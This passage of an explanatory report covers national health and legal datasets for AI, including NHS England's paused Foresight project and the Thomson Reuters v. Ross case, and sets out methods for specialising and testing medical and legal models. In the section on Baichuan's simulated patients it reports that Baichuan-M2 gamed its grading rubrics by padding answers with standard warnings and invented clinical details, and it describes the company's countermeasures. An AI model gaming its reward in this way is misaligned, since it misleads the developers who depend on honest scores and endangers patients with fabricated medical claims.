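Researchers at University College London (UCL) and King's College London have already tried to train a model on the health records of nearly everyone in England. They built the model, Foresight, inside NHS England's secure environment, using de-identified records of about 57 million people. According to Becaris Publishing, the data covered GP consultations, hospital admissions, diagnoses, procedures, prescriptions and Covid vaccinations, with more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. Foresight learns to predict the next medical event from the previous ones, much as a chatbot's model predicts the next word. The team started from Meta's Llama 2, as Ball reported in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (2025).

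The researchers had a good argument for using everyone's records. Chris Tomlinson of UCL, quoted by King's College London, said a model meant to benefit all patients needs to be trained on data from all kinds of patients. Medical research often leaves out minority groups and people with rare diseases, but a national dataset includes most of them.

The project drew objections in the spring of 2025, soon after UCL announced it. The NHS had collected the GP data for research on Covid-19. The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) told Pulse (*NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns*) that they hadn't known anyone was using the data to train an AI model. On 4 June the RCGP (2025) reported that a joint committee on GP computing had called for a pause and asked NHS England to refer itself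 to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. NHS England paused the project within days.

The dispute was mainly about permission, and the GPs did not allege that Foresight had leaked anything. NHS England described the project's aim as predicting health outcomes after the pandemic. That has some connection with Covid, but a model of how all diseases develop has many other uses. In a complaint to the ICO that July, medConfidential (2025) argued that NHS England couldn't show how it had decided that the processing was lawful. The only entry in the public register dated from 2020 and didn't describe Foresight, which began in 2023. When asked for its correspondence with NHS England about the model, the ICO withheld part of the information (*IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025).

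NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* still listed the project as paused in July 2026. The team has since published a preprint. According to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), it contains no results from the secure environment because the researchers hadn't asked for any outputs to be checked before the pause. medConfidential asks what the optimistic press release of 2025 was based on. It also objects to releasing the model and would let only the medical findings leave the environment. That would protect patients well, but a country that wanted a working model would get only findings such as "this drug helps these patients".

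So the largest national dataset in this debate has produced no public evidence of how well the model works. The technical work was apparently possible, and the computers and data were in place, but the government had asked for the data for one purpose and the researchers appeared to use it for another. A different legal basis might have saved the project.

### Permission in Europe and Britain

The European Union has tried to define in advance what health data may be used for. Its European Health Data Space regulation, in force since March 2025, will require hospitals, insurers and other holders of health data to make it available for approved secondary uses, meaning uses other than treating the patient. One of these is scientific research, which explicitly includes training and testing AI systems. The regulation forbids using the data for advertising or for decisions that harm people, such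 as raising their insurance premiums.

A developer will apply to a national health data access body for a permit and then work in a secure environment. Patients can opt out of having their data used this way. Only non-personal data may leave the environment, so whether a developer can take out a trained model may depend on whether regulators consider its weights anonymous. The rules on secondary use begin to apply in March 2029 for most kinds of data, including electronic health records, and in March 2031 for others, including genomic data. A European government that wants a medical model before then has to rely on its existing national laws.

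The regulation will probably help small countries most, because their developers will be able to request records from across the Union. But it doesn't reserve a country's records for that country's companies, so France will have a less exclusive claim to its hospital data, even as the data becomes more useful.

Britain is outside this scheme and is setting up its own service. According to HDR UK's *A defining moment*, the government announced the Health Data Research Service in April 2025 with up to £600 million from public funds and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity. The service is meant to be a single entry point for researchers, who now have to negotiate with many separate organisations. The plan is to start with GP, hospital, prescription and death records, and the aim is to cut researchers' waiting times from months or years to weeks.

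NHS England promised the first services by the end of 2026. In June 2026, a member of the Lords committee asked the service's chair, Nicola Blackwood, where researchers would apply, and she answered, "We have not built it yet." HDRS's *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026), published on 6 December, still described the service as being built. It announced £7.2 million for eleven projects that test ways of joining data. In one, a team led by UCL will link 750,000 heart scans to patients' wider records.

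GP records remain the largest gap. According to Understanding Patient Data, the government wants new national and regional arrangements in place by the end of 2027 for deciding who can use them. Ali, a trainee GP, worries that this would move control from clinicians to politicians. Doctors can also interrupt the supply of data. In May 2026 the BMA encouraged GPs in England to stop sharing patient data outside their practices during a dispute over their contract, as Tonkin reported in *BMA urges GPs to withhold patient data* (2026). The dispute had little to do with AI, but it would have affected a national model that needs fresh GP data every month.

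### Public judgments and private notes

Anyone may read a published judgment, but many decisions never reach a public database, so developers can't download them. The legal scholar Hanjo Hamann estimated in 2021 that German courts publish only about 1% of their decisions. In England, judges often decide routine eviction cases orally, without a written judgment. A model for the housing adviser would therefore learn much more about disputes that reached the appeal courts than about the ordinary ones the adviser usually handles.

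The UK's National Archives runs Find Case Law, the official online collection of judgments for England and Wales. Its standard licence lets people copy and republish judgments but excludes computational analysis, which includes using software to search the collection in bulk and extract information. Developers need a separate licence for that, which is free but requires them to explain what they plan to do and how they will guard against harm. Caution is warranted because judgments name real people, including some who never chose to be in court.

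In Canada the dispute over bulk copying has gone to court. In November 2024 CanLII, a non-profit funded by the country's lawyers that publishes judgments free, sued Caseway, which sells an AI legal research tool, in the Supreme Court of British Columbia. CanLII alleged that Caseway had downloaded about 3.5 million records in breach of its terms of use, and claimed copyright in the work it does to edit and organise them. Caseway replied that court decisions are public. The case was still pending in 2025, with the allegations unproven. Both sides have a point. CanLII has to pay for its servers and editors, but if the court upholds its terms, a non-profit set up to give the public access to the law will also decide who may train AI models on it.

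#### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Private publishers own much of the most useful legal material. Westlaw, an American research service owned by the Canadian company Thomson Reuters, adds headnotes to judgments. Each headnote briefly states a point of law and links to the passage where the judge made it. Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded Ross Intelligence to compete with Westlaw. Its software answered plain-language questions with passages from about ten million judgments, none of which were under copyright.

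Ross needed examples to teach the system which passages answered which questions. According to the appeal court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. To save effort, the writers based questions on thousands of Westlaw's headnotes. The "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote used for the question.

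Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020. On 29 September 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's copying was not fair use, the American exception for some unlicensed uses. The court gave weight to Ross's use of the material to build a direct competitor with a very similar purpose. The lower court's finding of infringement covered 2,243 headnotes.

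Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect an expression when there are very few ways to express the idea. The objection is serious because Westlaw's editors generally follow the judge's own words, and there are only so many ways to summarise a rule of law accurately. The same court had been more permissive in April 2026, when it found that it was probably fair use for a website to republish building standards that had become part of the law. But the law firm Sterne Kessler pointed out that the standards' owner had failed to prove it was losing business, and Thomson Reuters looked better placed to do that.

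Ross, which closed in 2021, asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the judges had "asked the wrong question" throughout, as Law360 reported in *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The court refused on 2 December 2026, and Ross plans to go to the Supreme Court, according to Faisal's *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (2026).

The ruling has no force outside the United States. Copyright law is also one of the few parts of this problem that a government can change by itself. Japan allows most copying for machine learning. The EU allows it for commercial use unless the copyright owner objects, while the UK's exception covers only non-commercial research. A government could also pay lawyers to write new headnotes for its own judgments. This would be slow, but the government would own the result.

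Ross obtained ten million judgments for free but got into legal trouble over the questions and labels. Thomson Reuters, which already has editors and headnotes, has now built its own legal model (Wilbur, *Thomson Reuters on why it built a proprietary AI model*, 2026). Some of the biggest owners of legal commentary are based in mid-sized economies, including Thomson Reuters in Canada and Wolters Kluwer in the Netherlands, but that doesn't give the Canadian or Dutch government a right to the material.

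#### Client files

Law firms' files contain the best examples of legal practice, such as advice letters, draft contracts and notes on why a case settled. Lawyers owe their clients confidentiality even after the work ends, so a firm generally can't give these files to a developer without the client's consent. Removing names may not help, because the facts of a large merger identify the companies. Law also has no equivalent of the NHS, since the files are spread across thousands of competing firms.

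Law firms also need to avoid disclosing data by accident. Law360 Canada's *Legal experts explore risks and benefits of AI's growing role* reports warnings that firms should check the privacy and data-retention risks of the AI tools they are rapidly adopting. Sending a client's documents to such a tool may also raise questions about legal privilege, the client's right to keep legal advice from a court or opponent.

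Governments have more freedom with their own files. As a client, a state could release legal advice written for its housing ministry. It could also pay legal aid lawyers to turn closed cases into fictional ones. This material would be weighted towards public law and include little on shipping contracts, but it would suit the housing adviser quite well.

### Is national data really an advantage?

Size is the weakest part of the claim. Foresight's data covers 57 million people, while a model called CoMET trained on 118 million patients in Epic Cosmos, according to *TWICE* (2026), a study of predictions in intensive care. Epic Cosmos pools records from 310 health systems that use software from the American company Epic. Most mid-sized economies have fewer than 118 million inhabitants.

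But a smaller dataset may be enough. Delphi-2M, which predicts future illnesses, learned from about 400,000 UK Biobank participants. *TEDDY* has only 1.84 million weights and learned from a single hospital system, yet it beat a far larger language model at predicting children's diagnoses. This is encouraging for Denmark or New Zealand, but a large American hospital can also do the same without waiting for a national programme. Small countries can also work together through federated learning, in which each hospital trains the model on its own records and shares only the changes to the weights. The study of three American systems trained a joint model this way on about 86,000 patients.

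A better argument for single-payer systems, where one public body pays for nearly everyone's care, is that they make it easier to link a patient's records. Americans often change insurers and hospitals, which leaves gaps in their records. In a single-payer system, researchers could in principle follow a patient from birth to death and see whether their pneumonia came back or a lower dose of a drug protected their kidneys. The Nordic countries come closest to this in practice. England can match a patient's records using their NHS number, but it hasn't yet managed to offer researchers routine access to linked GP records, so part of its advantage is still theoretical.

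National coverage also reduces a bias found in volunteer studies. About 5.5% of people invited to join UK Biobank took part, and they were healthier and better off than average. Ivarsson told the Lords committee that only about 3% to 5% of people opt out of having their NHS data used for research, though the rate varies by area and background. A model trained on nearly everyone's data should do better for groups that rarely volunteer, but it would still lack data on people who couldn't get an appointment.

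Yet medical knowledge transfers well between countries, so a country gains less from having its own patients in the data. In 2025, Shmatko and colleagues tested their model, Delphi-2M, on 1.9 million Danes without retraining it, and it still worked, with somewhat lower accuracy. A Danish hospital could reasonably ask whether closing that gap justifies a separate national model, or whether some extra training on Danish records would be enough. Legal knowledge transfers much less well, so a country's own judgments and lawyers matter more for legal models.

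Records also contain many mistakes. In a survey by Bell and colleagues (2020), about a fifth of more than 22,000 American patients who had read their doctors' notes reported finding an error, and two-fifths of those considered it serious. Diagnosis codes are also distorted because hospitals often use them to claim payment, and more data doesn't remove errors that everyone makes in the same direction.

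A model trained on accurate records can still be wrong about what a treatment does, even if 57 million records are linked rather than 57,000. *TWICE* gives the example of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors give them to patients whose pressure is dangerously low, so a model trained on the records may predict lower pressure after the drug. The model could still forecast which patients will deteriorate, but using it to decide what to prescribe would be dangerous.

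Finally, data goes out of date. Martínez García and colleagues (2014) checked recommendations from Spanish clinical guidelines and found that about one in five was out of date after three years. Foresight's records end in 2023 and include the worst of the pandemic, when people avoided hospitals and doctors postponed operations. In law, a single statute can make years of examples obsolete. The Renters' Rights Act abolished "no-fault" evictions by private landlords in England from 1 May 2026, so a model trained on older notices would have learned to check a document that those landlords can no longer use. Retrieval can supply the new Act, but people still have to write new worked examples and test cases. A government would probably gain more from paying housing lawyers to mark a few hundred recent notices every year than from a much larger archive of old ones.

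## How a general model is turned into a medical or legal one

A developer who has a good open-weight model, a set of guidelines or statutes and some marked cases can combine them in several ways. The cheapest method leaves the model's weights unchanged, while the most expensive trains them all from scratch. Most projects mix methods. This section covers them roughly in order of cost, though a long run of reward-based training can cost more than a short round of further pretraining.

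### Retrieval

To set up retrieval, developers split the documents into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. A small neural network, the embedding model, turns each passage into a list of numbers, and passages about similar subjects get similar lists. When a doctor asks about the pneumonia patient, the embedding model converts the question too, and the software fetches the passages whose numbers are closest. The language model then answers from these passages. Its weights don't change, so it can't lose any general ability.

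The search can go wrong, however. If a housing adviser asks about a notice served in April 2026, the software has to find the law as it stood before the Renters' Rights Act took effect on 1 May. The old and new rules use many of the same words, so an embedding model may not distinguish them. The language model may also misinterpret the right passage. Retrieval doesn't teach a method either, so a model that omits questions about allergies probably won't start including them because it has access to the hospital's drug list.

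Searching large collections is also expensive. *Tenet Research Preview*, from Harvey, an American company that sells AI tools to law firms, describes a test with about 100 million tokens of invented client files. General models reread the same files for every new question. Harvey and a partner, Engram, therefore trained a fairly small model on the files beforehand, which put some of the content into its weights and some into a million tokens of structured notes. This cut the tokens used in completed tasks by 58%. But the weights need retraining when the files change, and a firm would have to make sure the model didn't use one client's secrets to answer another client's question.

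### Imitating good answers

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on questions paired with good answers. The model learns to predict the text of the answer, just as it learned to predict text in pretraining. After enough examples in which a specialist lowers a dose and explains why, the model tends to do the same.

Few experts have time to write such answers, so developers often get them from a stronger model. For the medical model described in *Baichuan-M2* (2025), the Chinese company Baichuan started with more than 4 million candidate examples. DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose model, wrote most of the complex reasoning in them. When a question had a known answer, Baichuan discarded the attempts that got it wrong. Only about a fifth of the final 2 million examples were medical.

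Baichuan started from Qwen2.5-32B-Base, an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights. It preferred this to the newer Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba had already post-trained, because training was more stable and there was no earlier post-training to interfere. A country that relies on open weights may not always have this choice, since some developers release only the post-trained version of a model.

Google used a similar method for MedGemma, a family of medical models built on its open-weight Gemma 3. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google showed Gemini five exam questions at a time and asked it for new ones. This produced 500,000 questions, which Google reduced to a varied set of 200,000. A larger model answered these, and Google trained MedGemma on its answers and on the probabilities it had given to alternative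 tokens. Google could use its own model as the teacher, but a national laboratory would probably need another developer's model and permission to use it this way.

A model that learns by imitation also copies its teacher's mistakes, or it may learn a shortcut instead of the task. When Sellergren and colleagues trained the ordinary Gemma 3 to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, it gave the more common answer for every image. MedGemma, which had already been trained on many X-rays, did not have this problem.

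Specialised training can also damage a model's general abilities. The weights that help a model judge eviction notices also help it do arithmetic and follow instructions, so training only on thousands of notices can make it worse at both. This is why four-fifths of Baichuan's examples weren't medical. Developers can also limit the damage by stopping training early or restricting how much of the model they change.

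### Changing fewer numbers with LoRA

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a common way to restrict the change. Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Full fine-tuning can adjust every entry. With LoRA, developers freeze the original matrix W and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

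new matrix = W + B × A

The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row. For a table with four rows and four columns, that means training eight numbers instead of 16. The change in row 2, column 3 is the second number in B multiplied by the third number in A. At rank 64, the update is the sum of 64 tables, each made in this way from one column of B and one row of A.

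The saving grows with the size of the matrix. A matrix with 7,168 rows and 7,168 columns has about 51.4 million entries. At rank 64, B and A each have 7,168 × 64 numbers, so developers train 917,504 numbers instead of 51.4 million, or 1.8% as many. This mostly saves memory, because the training algorithm stores several extra values for every number it adjusts. The full model still has to run to produce answers.

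LoRA limits developers to fairly simple changes to each of the model's weight matrices. These changes are often enough to teach a model a new way of working, but they are less suited to teaching it a large body of new facts. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) found that, in tests on programming and mathematics, models trained with LoRA learned less than fully fine-tuned ones but kept more of their earlier abilities. That trade-off may suit a hospital that wants a specialist model with good general abilities.

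The update can also be a separate file, so a health service could keep one base model and load one update for radiology and another for discharge letters. Sellergren and colleagues used LoRA to adapt MedGemma to new image collections. MedGemma's lead over Gemma 3 was most noticeable when they used only a tenth of the training images, which is encouraging for a small country with few labelled scans.

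### Rewarding good answers

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. Developers don't have to write ideal answers, but they need a way to grade thousands of attempts. In medicine and law, they usually have a second language model, the judge, check each attempt against a rubric.

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), on the successor to Baichuan-M2, gives the formula for turning these checks into a reward. Each criterion has a weight between −10 and 10, with negative weights for things a good answer avoids. The software adds up the weights of the criteria the answer meets, subtracts the sum of all the negative weights, and divides by the sum of all weights, ignoring their signs, to get a reward between 0 and 1.

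Suppose the rubric for the pneumonia patient gives 10 points for lowering the dose, 5 for asking about allergies and −10 for recommending a drug the patient is allergic to. An answer that only lowers the dose gets (10 + 10) / 25 = 0.8. One that lowers the dose and asks about allergies but then recommends the dangerous drug gets (15 − 10 + 10) / 25 = 0.6. An answer that does none of these things gets (0 + 10) / 25 = 0.4. Training with these point values would therefore favour the dangerous answer over the harmless but useless one. Doctors might well disagree with that ranking, and they would have to notice the problem in the point values before training starts.

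The judge also makes mistakes. Baichuan found that, when asked whether an answer matched a negative criterion, the judge often assessed whether the answer was good instead of whether it contained the fault, so the company had to write separate instructions for positive and negative criteria.

#### Group sequence policy optimisation

Several medical and legal developers turn rewards into changes in the weights by comparing answers to the same question. One such method is group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), from Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*. The model writes a group of answers, and each answer i gets a reward r<sub>i</sub>. Its advantage is

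A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If four answers receive 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5, the mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation about 0.166. The advantages are therefore about 1.5, 0.3, −0.9 and −0.9. Training makes the first answer much more probable, the second slightly more probable, and the other two less probable.

Developers usually make several small updates with one batch of answers. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote them. GSPO measures how far it has moved with the ratio

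s<sub>i</sub> = (probability of answer i now / probability when the model wrote it)<sup>1/L<sub>i</sub></sup>

where L<sub>i</sub> is the answer's length in tokens. The exponent turns the change for the whole answer into an average change per token. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to increase

J = mean over the group of min( s<sub>i</sub>A<sub>i</sub> , clip(s<sub>i</sub>, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A<sub>i</sub> )

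The clip function holds s<sub>i</sub> within narrow limits, so once an answer's probability has changed enough, the algorithm gains nothing by pushing it further. Zheng and colleagues set the limits at 0.9997 and 1.0004 in their experiments. An average factor of 1.0004 per token still makes a 1,000-token answer about 1.5 times as probable.

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences between rewards. Rewards of 0.71, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.69 give the same advantages as those in the example, although the differences are a twentieth of the size and may just be noise from the judge. Baichuan-M2 avoids this by subtracting the mean without dividing. If all the answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them, so developers also need tasks that it sometimes does well and sometimes badly.

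An older method, GRPO, computes a separate ratio for every token. According to Zheng and colleagues, these ratios are so noisy in long answers that a large model may collapse and never recover. The problem is worse in the many large models that are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. In one Qwen model, a single update changed about 10% of the experts chosen for the same answer.

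Researchers disagree about why GSPO works. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) found that versions with and without the ratio as a weight on each answer learned at almost the same rate. This suggests that the clipping produces most of the benefit, although the evidence comes from one model on mathematics problems. A limitation described in *HISPO* (2026) matters more for lawyers. GSPO treats the whole answer as one unit, so if the best memo in a group contains an invented court judgment, training makes the invention more probable along with the rest of the memo.

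#### Harvey Tenet

Harvey announced its first legal model, Tenet, in August 2026. To make it, Harvey started with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and trained it on about 1,750 tasks. Each task had a short instruction like one a law firm partner might give, a client's files and a rubric averaging 50 criteria. The model worked inside a harness, software that gave it the files and tools to search them and write documents. A single attempt at a task could take more than 1,000 turns.

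Another Moonshot model, Kimi 2.6, judged the attempts. The reward combined the fraction of criteria met with a count of the legal issues resolved, plus a bonus for a perfect attempt. Harvey also slightly favoured concise work and had the judge re-mark groups of attempts with nearly tied scores to reduce noise. Using a judge from the same developer as the base model saves money, but the two models may have the same weaknesses. If both get a rule of tenancy law wrong, training could reinforce the error.

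Harvey used GSPO with LoRA at rank 64. Each optimiser step, or adjustment of the weights, used eight tasks with eight attempts at each. Each epoch, or round of training, had 150 steps, but Harvey doesn't give the number of epochs. It trained on public and artificial legal data and on material from human experts. It used no customer data, which avoided the confidentiality problem with client files.

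Even with LoRA, a very large model can leave a lot to train. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion weights, nearly all of them in the experts. Based on the published dimensions, a rank-64 update to all the experts would contain roughly 105 billion weights, which is about 4% of the model but more than three times the size of Baichuan-M2.

Tenet met every criterion on nearly twice as many unseen tasks as Kimi K3 did. Fireworks AI, the American company whose platform Harvey used, reports no significant loss on tests of legal knowledge. It is hard to tell from those tests whether Tenet got worse at medicine or programming. A law firm may not mind if it did, but a government that wanted one model for several ministries would need to check.

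Fireworks also describes an easily missed failure that can occur when the software that generates answers and the software that adjusts the weights round numbers differently. The model's probabilities then differ slightly between the two, and if the gap grows too large, rewards can collapse in the middle of training. To prevent this, Harvey recorded which experts the router chose for each token and used the same ones in training. Zheng and colleagues had presented GSPO as a way to avoid such precautions, but Harvey evidently thought this one worthwhile for a model with 896 experts. A national laboratory would need engineers who understand these problems, or would have to hire a company like Fireworks.

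#### What Tenet's training would cost

Harvey used about 150 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, the type of chip used to train AI models, for two months. If they ran all day for 60 days, that comes to 150 × 24 × 60 = 216,000 GPU-hours. Fireworks AI charges $15 an hour for a B300, which would make the bill $3.24 million. The price tracker CostBench lists Fireworks AI's rate from May 2026, closer to the time of the training, as $12, which gives $2.59 million. In October, Thunder Compute (2026) found hourly prices from $7.10 to $17.80 at different providers, or about $1.5 million to $3.8 million for the same hours. Customers who reserve chips for a year pay less.

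According to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, Kimi K3's weights became public on 27 July 2026, less than two months before the August announcement. Either Harvey had the weights early or the two months include work on another model.

This estimate covers only the chips for the main training run. It leaves out salaries, failed experiments, and possibly the computers that ran the judge. Writing the tasks could cost as much as the chips. If each one took a lawyer two days at $1,000 a day, 1,750 tasks would cost $3.5 million. Harvey probably paid less per task because it generated some artificially and had experts correct them.

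The largest omission is the base model, which Moonshot AI gave away. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the base model's predecessor, K2, was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, with 32 billion weights active for each. Researchers usually estimate training compute as six operations per active weight per token, which gives about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If each B300 performs 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations per second, pretraining K2 would take around 830,000 GPU-hours, or four times the Tenet figure. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active weights, so pretraining it on the same amount of text would take about 2.7 million GPU-hours. A country could repeat Harvey's work for a few million dollars only because the base model is free.

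Running the model is also expensive. Even at four bits per weight, Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 trillion bytes, so its weights alone would fill five or six B300 chips, while a model the size of Baichuan-M2 fits on one.

#### Baichuan's simulated patients

A model can write a legal memo from the files, but a doctor has to get information from a patient who may not mention what matters. Baichuan-M2 was therefore trained with simulated patients. Each had a personality, a social background and a medical history based on real, de-identified records. A patient with little money might resist an expensive treatment, for example. One part of the simulator wrote the patient's replies, another checked them against the record, and a third decided when the consultation was over. Without these checks, smaller simulators contradicted the record or volunteered information that the model should have had to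 ask for.

Baichuan found that simulated patients who took the initiative made consultations hard to reproduce, so for M3 it switched to patients who mostly answer what they are asked. In a quarter of the sessions, M3 joins a consultation partway through, just after the patient has interrupted with a worried question. This setup makes training steadier, but it gives M3 less practice with patients who ramble and contradict themselves, as real patients do.

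M2 had also learned to exploit its rubrics. Baichuan generated each rubric from the question alone, so it stayed the same however the model answered. M2 began to write long answers full of standard warnings and rare clinical details, some of them invented, because each addition might meet another criterion. For M3, the company kept a fixed set of criteria and added a second set that changes during training. Software searches for answers that score well but have hidden faults and drafts new criteria against those faults, which doctors then approve or reject. An approved criterion takes effect only if the model often violates it, and is dropped once the violations stop. Reviewing drafts takes the doctors less time than writing every criterion themselves, but Baichuan needs them throughout the training.

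M3 also has a separate fact check. One model splits each answer into single claims, and another searches clinical guidelines and other medical sources to decide whether each claim is supported, refuted or uncertain. Baichuan merges claims that mean the same thing and gives more weight to those central to the answer. If the penalty were simply the share of claims that are false, a model could reduce it by adding true but pointless claims or by saying as little as possible. Baichuan also removes nearly all of the penalty when the rubric score is below 0.75 and applies almost the full amount above 0.95, so that M3 doesn't become too cautious before it has learned to reason. As a result, an answer with a low rubric score gets almost the same reward whether it is accurate or full of invented facts.

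To save searches, the system reuses earlier verdicts for claims that are identical or close in meaning, eventually covering about 80% of claims. Baichuan admits that the system may treat claims with slightly different doses as equivalent. The company relies on a later step to correct this, but that step also groups claims by similarity, so it seems unlikely to reliably separate a safe dose from a dangerous one.

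For long consultations, M3's training scores individual turns as well as the whole conversation. The reward for a faulty turn is multiplied by a factor, such as 0.1 for repeating a question or 0.9 for stiff wording. Suppose the best answer in the earlier example, with a reward of 0.9, was a consultation in which the model asked one question twice. The advantage of the turn that repeats the question becomes (0.09 − 0.65) / 0.166, or about −3.4, while the other turns keep 1.5. The model can then learn to avoid the repetition without unlearning the rest of a good consultation. This partly solves the problem that *HISPO* raises, provided the software detects the faulty turn.

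Finally, Baichuan had to combine skills that interfere with one another during training. It trained separate models for questioning patients, for giving health advice, and for general reasoning and following instructions. It then trained a single student model, first to imitate their answers and then to write its own with guidance from those models and the rewards.

### Continued pretraining

If the base model's training data included too little medicine or law, developers can resume pretraining on text from the field. Baichuan did this for Baichuan-M2 before training the model to imitate answers, using textbooks, drug databases, clinical guidelines and de-identified patient records. It had much of this text rewritten more clearly, under rules meant to keep the rewriting from adding new facts, and inserted notes that spelled out the reasoning.

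To protect the model's general ability, Baichuan trained it on a mix of medical, general and mathematical text in a ratio of 2:2:1. On the general and mathematical text, the training penalised the model when its probabilities differed from those of the original Qwen model. This takes extra computing time on material that teaches the model nothing new.

Google's experience with MedGemma suggests that continued pretraining is more useful for images than for text. The versions that read images have an image encoder, a network of 400 million weights that converts a picture into numbers for the language model. Gemma 3's encoder had learned mostly from ordinary pictures, in which tiny differences of grey seldom matter. Sellergren and colleagues trained it further on millions of medical images with descriptions, including X-rays, skin photographs and tissue samples. For CT scans, they used the red,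 green and blue channels of a colour image to show three contrast settings, one for bone and lung, one for soft tissue and one for brain.

Medical images made up only 2% of this mixture. The team adjusted the share of each image type during trial runs, for instance using fewer tissue samples if the encoder began to memorise them and more skin photographs if it was still improving on those. The language model then had to learn to use the altered encoder's output, so the team continued its pretraining with 12% medical images. Distillation and reinforcement learning followed. MedGemma's scores on general tests fell only slightly.

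The researchers added no medical text during continued pretraining, because Gemma 3's training data already included so much text of all kinds. They skipped this stage for MedGemma 27B Text because post-training alone gave better results in early experiments. A country planning a medical chatbot might therefore spend its money on worked cases and rubrics first. The priority could be different for law in a small language, since a general model's training data may include very little of it.

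Developers have to repeat the work whenever they move to a newer base model. The memorisation problem gets worse if they include patient records or client files, because this stage trains the model to reproduce the text itself.

### Training from scratch

A developer that trains from scratch starts with random weights, so the model has to learn everything, including grammar and common sense, from the developer's data. In return, the developer controls all the data and doesn't depend on anyone else's base model. Baichuan trained a model this way before it made M2. *Baichuan-M1* (2025) describes a model that was built for medicine from the start but learned mainly from other text. Of its 20 trillion training tokens, just over 1 trillion were medical.

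During training at this scale, the model's errors can also suddenly shoot up, forcing the team to go back to an earlier version and lose days of expensive work. Moonshot AI developed a new training technique to keep this from happening to Kimi K2.

Within a year of releasing M1, Baichuan had switched to Alibaba's Qwen as the base for M2. It took some of the examples that M2 was trained to imitate from the datasets it had built for M1.

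## How medical and legal ability is tested

A ministry that has paid for a medical or legal model needs to know whether it works. Testers can give the model exam questions, mark its written answers against a rubric, assign it a complete professional task, or observe what happens when people use it. Exam questions are by far the cheapest of these tests, and trials with users are the closest to real practice.

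### Exam questions

MedQA is the best-known medical test. Its English version has 1,273 test questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each describes a patient and offers a short list of answers, so software can mark the test in seconds. Human candidates need about 60% to pass. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on a collection of medical tests, and the average MedQA score was 78%, even though many of the models were small. On MedXpertQA, a newer set of specialist questions, the average was 24%.

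MedQA can't show which model is best once several score around 95%. One percentage point is about 13 questions, and chance alone can move a score in that range by a point in either direction. The questions also mostly test recall, which the best models have largely mastered.

Marking errors can occur even in multiple-choice tests. Warner and colleagues found that models lost marks when they gave correct answers in an unexpected format, which medically trained models did more often than others. A marking program that accepts only the expected format would therefore underrate specialised models, so the team wrote one that accepts more formats. Some models, especially small ones, also gave different answers when the researchers changed the order of the options.

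LegalBench has 162 short legal tasks with more than 200,000 examples. In one task, the model must classify how distinctive a trademark is, and the right answer might be "fanciful". The standard marking software accepts only that exact word and rejects "the mark is fanciful". Harvey had its model answer in a fixed format to avoid this problem. LegalBench also misses differences that matter in longer work. According to Fireworks AI, Tenet did much better than Kimi K3 on agent tasks but not on LegalBench.

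LEXam, from 2025, is closer to what a law student faces, with 4,886 questions in German and English from 340 exams at the University of Zurich. More than half require a long written answer, which is harder to mark than a multiple-choice one, and these questions come with guidance on the reasoning examiners expected.

### Written answers and rubrics

OpenAI's HealthBench, also from 2025, consists of 5,000 health conversations. The model writes the next reply, and a marker checks it against a rubric written by doctors. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

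On this scale, an answer that only lowers the dose scores 10 / 15, or 67%, on the earlier rubric for the pneumonia patient. An answer that also asks about allergies but then recommends the dangerous drug scores (10 + 5 − 10) / 15, or 33%, and one that does none of these things scores zero. As with Baichuan's formula, the dangerous answer scores higher than the useless one, so a good average score doesn't rule out dangerous advice.

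Rubrics also tend to favour long answers, as Baichuan found with M2. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, therefore adjusts HealthBench scores for length in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

PRBench, from the American company Scale AI, applies the same approach to law and finance. Harvey reports that Kimi K3 met only 36.0% of the criteria on a subset of 250 hard PRBench questions. But PRBench and HealthBench both give the model the relevant facts, while a lawyer usually has to find them by searching through many documents.

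### The Legal Agent Benchmark

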